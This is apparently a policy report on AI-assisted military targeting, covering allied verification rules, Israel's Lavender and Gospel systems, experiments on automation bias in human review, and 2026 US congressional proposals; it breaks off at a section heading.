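The British commander has to verify that this house is currently a lawful target. A British drone watching the house could provide independent evidence. A call to the American intelligence team would add much less if the team had used the same data as Maven, though it could reveal that the newest image was a year old. The commander in The Cove's scenario made such a call, which was worthwhile but did not provide corroboration.

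British officials should have done some of the checking before the operation. JSP 936 requires the responsible senior officer to be satisfied that any foreign AI "and/or related data" that Britain uses meets British policy. It is doubtful whether this covers a case in which a commander receives only a target folder. The Ministry of Defence recognises that allies may share AI outputs as well as software, but the compulsory check does not specifically mention outputs. Britain's labelling rule does not bind American staff, so the commander may not know that software nominated the house as a target.

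The British safeguard would be weaker if British software nominated the house and an American commander approved the strike. The senior officer "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that an ally will use British AI in line with British policy, but this is not compulsory. An Australian commander approving the strike would have a legal duty to verify the target but, according to The Cove, Australia has not published a national procedure for doing so.

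War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that allied governments should agree now on which targeting judgements must remain human. They could also agree on what information must accompany a target nomination. If the target folder stated whether AI was involved, when someone last confirmed the building's use and which sources the software drew on, the approving commander could look for evidence that the nominating ally had not already used. The commander would also need the authority to send the folder back if any of this information was missing.

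## Israel's rule that analysts must confirm AI-generated targets

Israel's military says that an analyst must independently examine each target before an attack, whatever software helped to find it. But intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war, which began after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, describe checks that took about 20 seconds and often established only that the target was male. The stated rule is still stricter than Britain's, under which staff only "should" look for other sources, and Australia has no published procedure for AI-recommended targets.

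### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on official statements, press reports and material published by the Israeli military. It says these targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", large civilian structures that the military reportedly attacks for the psychological effect. The public knows little about how the software chooses targets.

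Much of the reporting on Gospel draws on a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. The two outlets spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, according to Dawn's *Probe reveals AI system generated targets for Israel in Gaza* (2023). Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, has said the system produced 100 targets in a day during the May 2021 fighting, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before. These figures count proposed targets, not strikes, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said it had used AI to select many of them, and that Gospel reduced civilian casualties.

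Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, another investigation for +972 and Local Call, interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war. They said the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender uses a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give the software a list of known militants and data on everyone else, without marking who is a civilian. The software looks for features that the known militants share, then ranks everyone else by how closely they match. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

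The technical details come mainly from two Israeli officers. The head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described such a tool in a 2023 lecture. Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing bombardment also do. Nobody outside the military knows the exact inputs, but in an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say they likely also include payments, family ties, and drone and camera footage.

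Lavender's training examples may have made mistakes more likely. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on these examples would learn to treat some ordinary civilian communication patterns as suspicious.

A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts an officer when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function.

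### Two accounts of the check

The Israel Defence Forces (IDF) set out the rule in a statement published by the British newspaper The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the IDF's directives. The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation in June of that year and last updated it in October 2026. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the IDF also says in that explanation that an authorised officer must approve Gospel's suggestions after the analyst has investigated them.

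The officers who spoke to Abraham describe a different procedure for suspected junior militants in the early part of the war.

| Question | The Israeli military | Officers quoted by Abraham |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack | A machine whose lists officers could adopt as if a person had made the decision |
| What must an analyst check? | Whether each target meets the law and the military's directives | Whether the target is male |
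| How long does this take? | Not stated | About 20 seconds, according to one senior officer |
| How does the military weigh civilian deaths? | Individually for each target | With a fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant |

According to the officers, the short check replaced a much longer one. In earlier wars, staff cross-checked the evidence that a person was a senior militant, found the person's home and confirmed when they were there. Sources told The Guardian that several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October, the military decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing, regardless of rank, which produced too many names for the old method.

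About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found the system about 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. They still checked that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The senior officer said this check was quick because it involved recognising a male voice.

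Both accounts can be partly true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what their units did. The military also says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is harder to accept, because in his 2023 lecture the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine "for finding new terrorists" by their similarity to known ones. He also said that people make the final decision, which is consistent with the rule.

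The officers' account also has weaknesses, because they spoke anonymously and disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. That fits poorly with approval coming two weeks into the war, and with another officer's recollection that the list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. Abraham later said in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast, that for many months, apart from limits on civilian deaths, the only supervision was checking the target's sex.

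### What later reporting confirms

Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account but does not confirm that analysts spent 20 seconds checking each name. *The New York Times* found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, according to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). Abraham's sources gave a similar figure for strikes on junior militants. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the *London Review of Books* that her own sources had confirmed that the military used Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely.

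Many other publications repeat the figures of 20 seconds and 90%, but they don't corroborate them because the figures come from the same small group of officers. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives the 20-second figure and credits +972. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems, though it says the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy.

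When *The Washington Post* investigated the Israeli military's use of AI, the military maintained that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate, *The Jerusalem Post* reported. Error rates from before and after the software was introduced could support this claim, but the military isn't known to have published any.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 at the Venice film festival, where Abraham and Rachel Szor showed *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's secret methods in Gaza. Abraham had also helped reveal an Israeli intelligence database that implied 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure is not Lavender's error rate, because it includes people who died beside a correctly identified militant and people killed in attacks that did not involve Lavender.

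Reports have since linked Israeli AI targeting to Lebanon and Iran. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, a May 2026 Los Angeles Times article by Bulos, describes the use of phone data to target people in Lebanon. The evidence from Iran is much weaker. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank, alleged that Israel bombed Tehran's Police Park because AI had mistaken it for a police site and nobody had checked. He offered no proof that software chose the park, and a person reading a map could have made the same mistake.

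### What 90% accuracy could mean

The meaning of the 90% depends on whom the staff sampled. Abraham describes a sample of people whom the system had selected, in which case the figure is the system's precision, the share of its selections that were correct. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. If the sample had 300 people, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points either way, so the number of wrong names could be from about 2,400 to 5,000.

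If the staff had instead sampled the whole population, 90% would be overall accuracy, which would not show how often the list was right. The reported numbers rule this reading out. If Gaza had 2.3 million people, including 40,000 militants, and the system had flagged 37,000 civilians and missed every militant, it would have made 77,000 errors. Its overall accuracy would still have been about 97%, well above 90%, even though it was wrong about everyone on its list.

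The 90% could have come from a sample of a narrower group, such as adult men. The table uses an illustrative population of 500,000 men, of whom 40,000 are militants.

| | Militants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,500 | 23,500 | 37,000 |
| Not flagged | 26,500 | 436,500 | 463,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 460,000 | 500,000 |

Here the system classifies 450,000 of the 500,000 men (90%) correctly, but only about 36% of the men it flags are militants. The reporting doesn't suggest that the staff sampled this way, and Ynetnews, relaying The Guardian, also describes a check of the system's predictions. But an officer who heard only "90% accurate" could not have known which of the two cases applied.

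Even if 90% was the precision, it might not have held in practice, for three reasons. The first is that officers moved the threshold. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. Suppose the original threshold flagged 20,000 people with 90% precision, and a lower one added 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were militants. Precision over the whole list would fall to about 76%, and the number of wrong names would rise from 2,000 to 8,800. The army would have needed a new sample each time it lowered the threshold.

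Abraham reports that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. If they counted a clerk at a Hamas-run ministry as a correct result, the share of lawful targets was below 90%. They may also have used the same phone data as Lavender and so tended to repeat its mistakes.

Finally, the sample check covered whether a person had links to Hamas, not whether the bomb would reach that person. The senior officer said most mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Suppose the identification was right in 90% of cases, the phone was still with the right person in 90%, and that person was still at home when the bomb fell in 90%. If these errors were independent, only about 73% of strikes would reach the intended militant.

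### What an independent check would have required

Checking that the target was male could correct few of these errors. A man who had borrowed or inherited a militant's phone would pass the check. If Lavender flagged 90 militants and 10 civilians, and half of the civilians were women, the check would remove the five women and leave five civilian men. The real share of women is unknown.

An independent check needs evidence that did not go into the score. An analyst who listens to calls on a phone that Lavender has already analysed may learn something new from the conversation, but cannot tell from the number alone who owns the phone. Payroll records, an informant's account or footage of the suspect engaged in military activity would be stronger evidence. The military's statement to The Guardian doesn't define "independent" or set a minimum number of sources.

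Someone also has to confirm the target's location shortly before the strike. One officer told Abraham about a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family to another house before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. Human Rights Watch considers phone location alone too imprecise for such strikes, partly because people in a war often change or share phones.

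The remaining safeguard was the estimate of civilian deaths, and the officers said that software produced it. The software took the number of people living in a house before the war and reduced it by the proportion thought to have left the neighbourhood. If that proportion was half, it counted ten residents as five. The house might have been empty or full of displaced relatives, and the officers said nobody watched it to find out.

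Analysts would also have had to write a short note on the evidence for each name, other than the score, so that a superior could see whether they had investigated anything. The military could then calculate how often analysts refused a name. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it flagged, analysts who caught every mistake would have refused about one name in ten. A rate near zero would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping, though a higher rate would not prove that analysts had refused the right names. The statement to The Guardian does not give a refusal rate.

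Time was the main obstacle to longer checks. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 18,500 hours at half an hour each, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. That is a lot of work for a force at war, but not obviously impossible, and the force did not have to attack all 37,000 people at once.

One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer, defended the short check. He argued that only a senior commander was worth an officer's time, and that in war the army had to accept some mistakes about junior militants. He also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This second argument has some force, because grief and anger distort judgement, but it supports using software as a second opinion more than dropping the analyst's investigation. The argument about junior militants is weaker. If, as Sari holds, the certainty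 required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, bombing a junior militant in a family home calls for more certainty, because the strike gains little and endangers many.

Reviews after the strikes could have shown whether the 90% figure was accurate. According to Abraham's sources, the army stopped checking whom it had killed when the target was a junior militant marked by AI. A later +972 investigation reportedly found that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. The investigation also reportedly counted only about 150 cases that the army had examined by August 2026. Both +972 findings come second-hand from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. If the army did record all these people as terrorists, its records would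 show no errors, however many it made.

### Whether the software or its use was at fault

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2024 that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on output from Lavender or Gospel without sufficient scrutiny or further information and harmed civilians as a result. Such attacks could amount to war crimes. The conclusion is conditional because the organisation could not document when the military had used the tools or what other intelligence it had.

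Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but in its statement the military accepts the duties to take precautions and to examine each target. A precision of 90% might satisfy some of the looser national standards of certainty. But it would not by itself fulfil the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because that duty also covers practicable checks that nobody carried out.

Legal scholars and campaigners disagree about where the fault lies. Assaad and Dorsey think both systems could in principle pass an Article 36 review, but they see a wider failure in Gaza to follow the basic rules on attacks. Human Rights Watch objects to the method itself, arguing that positive-unlabelled learning is inadequate for identifying lawful targets and that a suspicion score reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian. Woodcock and Rehak also argue that using such software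 leads to systematic violations.

A weapons review could cover how officers use the software as well as the software itself. Reviewers could approve Lavender only with a fixed threshold and a specified check, so that lowering the threshold or shortening the check would require a new review. Assaad and Dorsey consider models whose reasoning nobody can question ill-suited to military decisions, so reviewers who applied their criteria might reject Lavender anyway.

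In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch says an armed force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it caused the shortage. The officers' account fits this description, since they said superiors shouted at them for more targets. The organisation calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. Depending on how states read "basis", that could stop an analyst from following up a lead from the software with a full investigation. A narrower rule would forbid an attack unless the evidence was sufficient without the AI system's score, which is close to what the Israeli military says its directives already require.

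## Evidence on whether people catch an AI system's errors

Israel's rule, like nearly every rule described so far, relies on a person to notice when the software is wrong. In a war, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether an approved target was correct. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they know the correct answer and can count how often people miss the software's mistakes.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

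Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten aircraft under time limits, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

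The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The results for people with the most AI background are based on few participants, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

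These percentages count every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance on AI, which is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. Participants also did little better than chance during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) when guessing would have produced 50%. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained analysts.

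### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports a May 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

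| How often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| In rounds where the AI was wrong (the study's estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| In rounds where the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right (rough estimate) | About 10% | About 35% |

The last row is the most relevant to a human check because it concerns people who had the right answer and gave it up. It is an estimate, not a result from the study, and it assumes that the AI was wrong in half the rounds and that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%.

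The study also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concluded that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much. The 45% figure is probably too high. The study counted 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions), so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it.

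The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the study can't establish this. More of them were studying science or engineering, they took the survey three years later, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict who would make mistakes, which weakens the case that lessons about AI made the difference. General military training or greater motivation could also explain the gap.

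The experiment tested errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software gave no warning. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which is an error of omission.

### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

An Israeli study came closer to real targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a detailed replica of an AI targeting system, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system.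 The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But soldiers could trust the AI less than an officer and still trust both too much. Willingness to approve a strike also doesn't show how well someone can spot a false target. If better explanations lead people to approve more of the AI's recommendations, they help only if the additional recommendations are correct.

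The findings don't refute the officers who described 20-second checks on Lavender's names, because participants in an experiment have no superior shouting for more targets and nobody dies if they are wrong. Shereshevsky himself calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

Australian researchers found that cadets largely ignored an AI decision-support system. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a harmless object such as a phone or camera. The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. The AI labelled the objects correctly in some clips, wrongly in others and not at all in the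 rest.

Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to whether the cadets made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves, and caution against assuming the same would happen in battle. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Unlike an analyst checking a risk score, the cadets could see for themselves what the stranger was holding. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and reassuring results may not either.

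Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to study what makes them trust AI (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko, 2026). In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented systems that differed in several features at once, which let him estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), he reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power.

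Lushenko measured officers' stated trust and did not test whether they could catch an error, but his results suggest a risk in relying on several layers of review. If officers trust a system more because someone else oversees it, each reviewer may check less carefully, assuming another has already checked.

### Accidents in the field

In 2003 the automation in Patriot air-defence systems contributed to two accidents in which missiles hit friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, and killed three people in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them more likely.

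Experiments with individuals leave out that practice. A participant at West Point could reject the AI's advice without consequences, whereas a Patriot crew worked under procedures that favoured the machine. Teaching the crew about automation bias might have achieved less than changing the default. *What is Human in Judgment?* similarly argues that if decision-support procedures place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the operator.

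People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A human check can therefore introduce an error as well as remove one. Three accidents are too few to show which failure is more common, but they all involved trained crews under pressures that none of the experiments described here reproduced.

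### How often language models state falsehoods

The number of errors a reviewer has to catch depends on the software. Kane and Chaudhry cite error rates of 27–85% for language models' answers to short factual questions, and up to 94% for questions about things that don't exist. An intelligence analyst could end up asking such a question if a source had invented a militia unit.

The figures come from a benchmark in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) that generates questions from Wikipedia for models to answer from memory. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong, though Kane and Chaudhry's wording implies a share of all questions. If a model declines 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 108 of the other 400 wrong, its hallucination rate is 27%, although it gave false answers to only 11% of all the questions.

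The results are old and hard to compare with those of newer tests. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) used the same procedure on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. But it used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and mark the answers, where the original test had used Llama models. A difference between the two sets of results could come from the models tested, the questions or the marking.

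Bang and colleagues distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which are inconsistent with a model's training data, from intrinsic ones, which contradict or add to the document the user supplied. The short factual questions test for the first kind, while a summary of an intercepted call is mainly at risk of the second. They consider intrinsic hallucinations generally easy to verify because a checker can compare the output with the source. This supports the intelligence agencies' rule on citing original sources, provided someone checks the summary against the call's transcript.

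Their definition does not count a false statement as a hallucination if it agrees with what the model learned or was given. A model that repeated the military database's description of the Minab school would have made no error on a test that used this definition. A model that silently corrected a mistake in a document would have hallucinated, even though the result was true. An analyst would want to know about that mistake, since it may show that the document's source is unreliable.

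A defence ministry could measure what it needs more directly by giving each new model several hundred old intercepts to summarise, having linguists compare the summaries with the recordings, and counting the fabrications and important omissions.

### Which kinds of review help

Both aircraft experiments required participants to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so the cadets' 8% error rate occurred with that safeguard in place. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much the order helped. The method is practical for images, because an analyst can classify a truck in seconds before the software's label appears. For a risk score, making a first judgement would require a full investigation of the person.

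**Showing how far to trust the system.** Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The young civilians in the comparison group hardly reacted to the description. Advice from the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were following a label, and a misleading one could have led them to wrong answers. The study presents their response as good calibration, which it would be if the description were true. Targeting software may attach a confidence score to each answer, but the experiments described only the adviser's general record.

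**Explaining the output.** The Israeli participants no longer distrusted the AI when they had fuller information, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An interface that lists the sources behind a target and prompts the analyst to open them is therefore more promising than one that adds a paragraph justifying the output.

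A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in a medical informatics journal, cited in the same study, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software whose accuracy was constantly high than with software whose accuracy varied. An analyst may therefore stop checking a system that has been right hundreds of times. The aircraft experiments may understate this danger, since the advice they gave participants was wrong about half the time.

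Planted false targets could keep analysts alert and would also measure how many errors they catch. The measurement needs a fair number of planted targets, because an analyst who catches all of 50 could still be missing about 6% of real errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. Commanders would also need a technical block to stop a planted target from reaching a weapon, so exercises are the safer place to start.

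The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers work separately. If each misses 20 of 100 false targets and their mistakes are unrelated, about four will get past both, but if the second reviewer follows the first, all 20 will. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that second reviewers may do this. Participants changed their answers about 24% of the time on the advice of a well-trained human analyst, even if they had done well when practising. The second reviewer should therefore record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's.

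**Training.** The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare two different groups. A better test would randomly assign similar analysts to different courses and measure how many false targets they accepted. Trainers should also check that analysts don't start rejecting correct outputs, since *What is Human in Judgment?* concludes that reducing one kind of error does not automatically reduce the other.

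Proposals for new US rules also include a minimum review time. Participants in the aircraft experiments had 10 or seven seconds for each identification. In the large survey, they relied on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone. More time would help an analyst who can use it to open a transcript or request a new image, but it would do little for one who has only the software's score.

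Most of this evidence comes from civilians or cadets making ten or twelve decisions at a screen. The Israeli participants were serving personnel, but the strikes they faced were simulated. An analyst in a war may review hundreds of targets while tired and under orders to hurry, so a review design that works in these experiments still needs testing at that pace and volume before a force relies on it.

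## US proposals from Congress, AI companies and researchers

The experiments on human review suggest that reviewers catch more errors when they have their own evidence and enough time to use it. In 2026, US senators, the AI company Anthropic and several researchers proposed binding limits or checks, some of which would address those needs. None of the congressional proposals had become law by early December, though parts could still pass in the annual defence bill.

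### Six Senate bills

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing throughout a system's life, and categories of AI based on how much human judgment each needs |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and records of targeting decisions |
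| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI in nuclear launches, some domestic surveillance, and autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, and audit records for high-consequence uses |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Training and design that help commanders understand how and where a weapon operates, and retention of targeting records |
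| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | An assessment of how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel |

Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs is close to an output check, but it works only if someone notices the uncertainty. The database entry for the Minab school was out of date but may not have looked uncertain. Warnings may not be enough either, since Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school. A stronger rule would block approval until a named officer had recorded how the doubt was resolved.

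Slotkin's bill contains the only performance benchmark that Just Security identifies. The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained people doing similar work. An early version of Maven would have failed such a test. It correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30% in snow. These figures don't measure the current software's accuracy, but they show how much results depend on test conditions. The Defense Department would also have to measure how often its own analysts are wrong, and to count false identifications separately from missed targets, because false identifications are the errors that endanger civilians.

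Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons from legal and review requirements. One exemption covers systems that the Secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, as long as people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object after being notified. The Secretary would supply Congress with the evidence.

### An accountable commander and a record

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, would write much of the department's directive on autonomous weapons into law. The same senior officials would review weapons before development and before fielding, with similar exemptions. The advantage of a statute is that the department could not rewrite it or waive it through the Barrier Removal Board.

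Schiff also adds to the directive. Defensive weapons would lose their exemption if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and reviewers would have to certify that the weapons could tell military targets from civilians there. Tests would have to include realistic civilian behaviour. Operators would get real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind the system's output. If that feedback included the age of the data, it would address one of the failures at Minab.

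The bill's most useful provision for investigators would require the military to keep the target selection data, the "decision logic" and a record of the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review to establish whether the operators followed the rules. With such records for Minab, investigators could see what the software recommended, who examined the recommendation and what they looked at.

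The provision might not apply to Maven. Its design and testing rules cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. Software on a headquarters computer may not be a weapon system, so these rules might not cover it, just as the directive does not. Schiff's list of prohibited uses also covers intelligence analysis and planning, but a ban on unlawful use doesn't specify what an analyst must check.

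The accountability rule also has a practical problem. Schiff defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and expects that person to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". In a campaign with 1,000 targets a day, that officer could approve classes of attack but could not examine each target. Junior staff would still do the checking, although the public would know whom to hold responsible. The bill makes it optional to test whether those staff have enough time to reject a recommendation.

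### What reached the defence bill

These ideas are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee included many of them in its version for fiscal 2027. Section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, so it is broader than the directive. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee defines this as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, to ensure that it is lawful, and to understand the context in which the weapon operates.

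That definition fits weapons better than decision support. Maven does not use force, so a commander has nothing to terminate, and the danger is that people will believe what it displays when it is wrong. The section's other requirements are more useful for decision-support software. The department would sort systems into two risk tiers with matching levels of human judgment, test them in realistic conditions and record their failures in a repository. The Senate bill would also require training in how to question and override AI outputs. It keeps Slotkin's three bans but drops her waiver, which makes the ban on autonomous lethal force stricter and apparently removes the waiver's error-rate test.

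The House version is less detailed. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Section 1524 would require the department to update its directive to cover AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, with rules on testing, traceability and human intervention. This would close the directive's largest gap but leave the department to write the rules.

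Neither chamber's proposals address the pace of operations. Just Security notes that they don't establish how much time or information an operator needs, or how to check work done early in target development. None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before deployment, or provides for investigations when AI may have contributed to deaths. The bills also focus on the law of war, although US forces have killed more than 200 people in boat strikes that Just Security places outside armed conflict.

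The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee had approved its own by 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and by mid-November the full Senate had not returned to the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two committees negotiated a compromise instead. In early December it was expected to be released within days, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet clear whether the compromise kept the AI targeting provisions.

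If Congress does not enact the bill by 3 January 2027, it expires and the committees start again. That would not necessarily hurt these proposals, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who co-sponsored one of the six bills, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Adam Smith, who would chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and closer examination of contracts with private companies.

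### The September hearing

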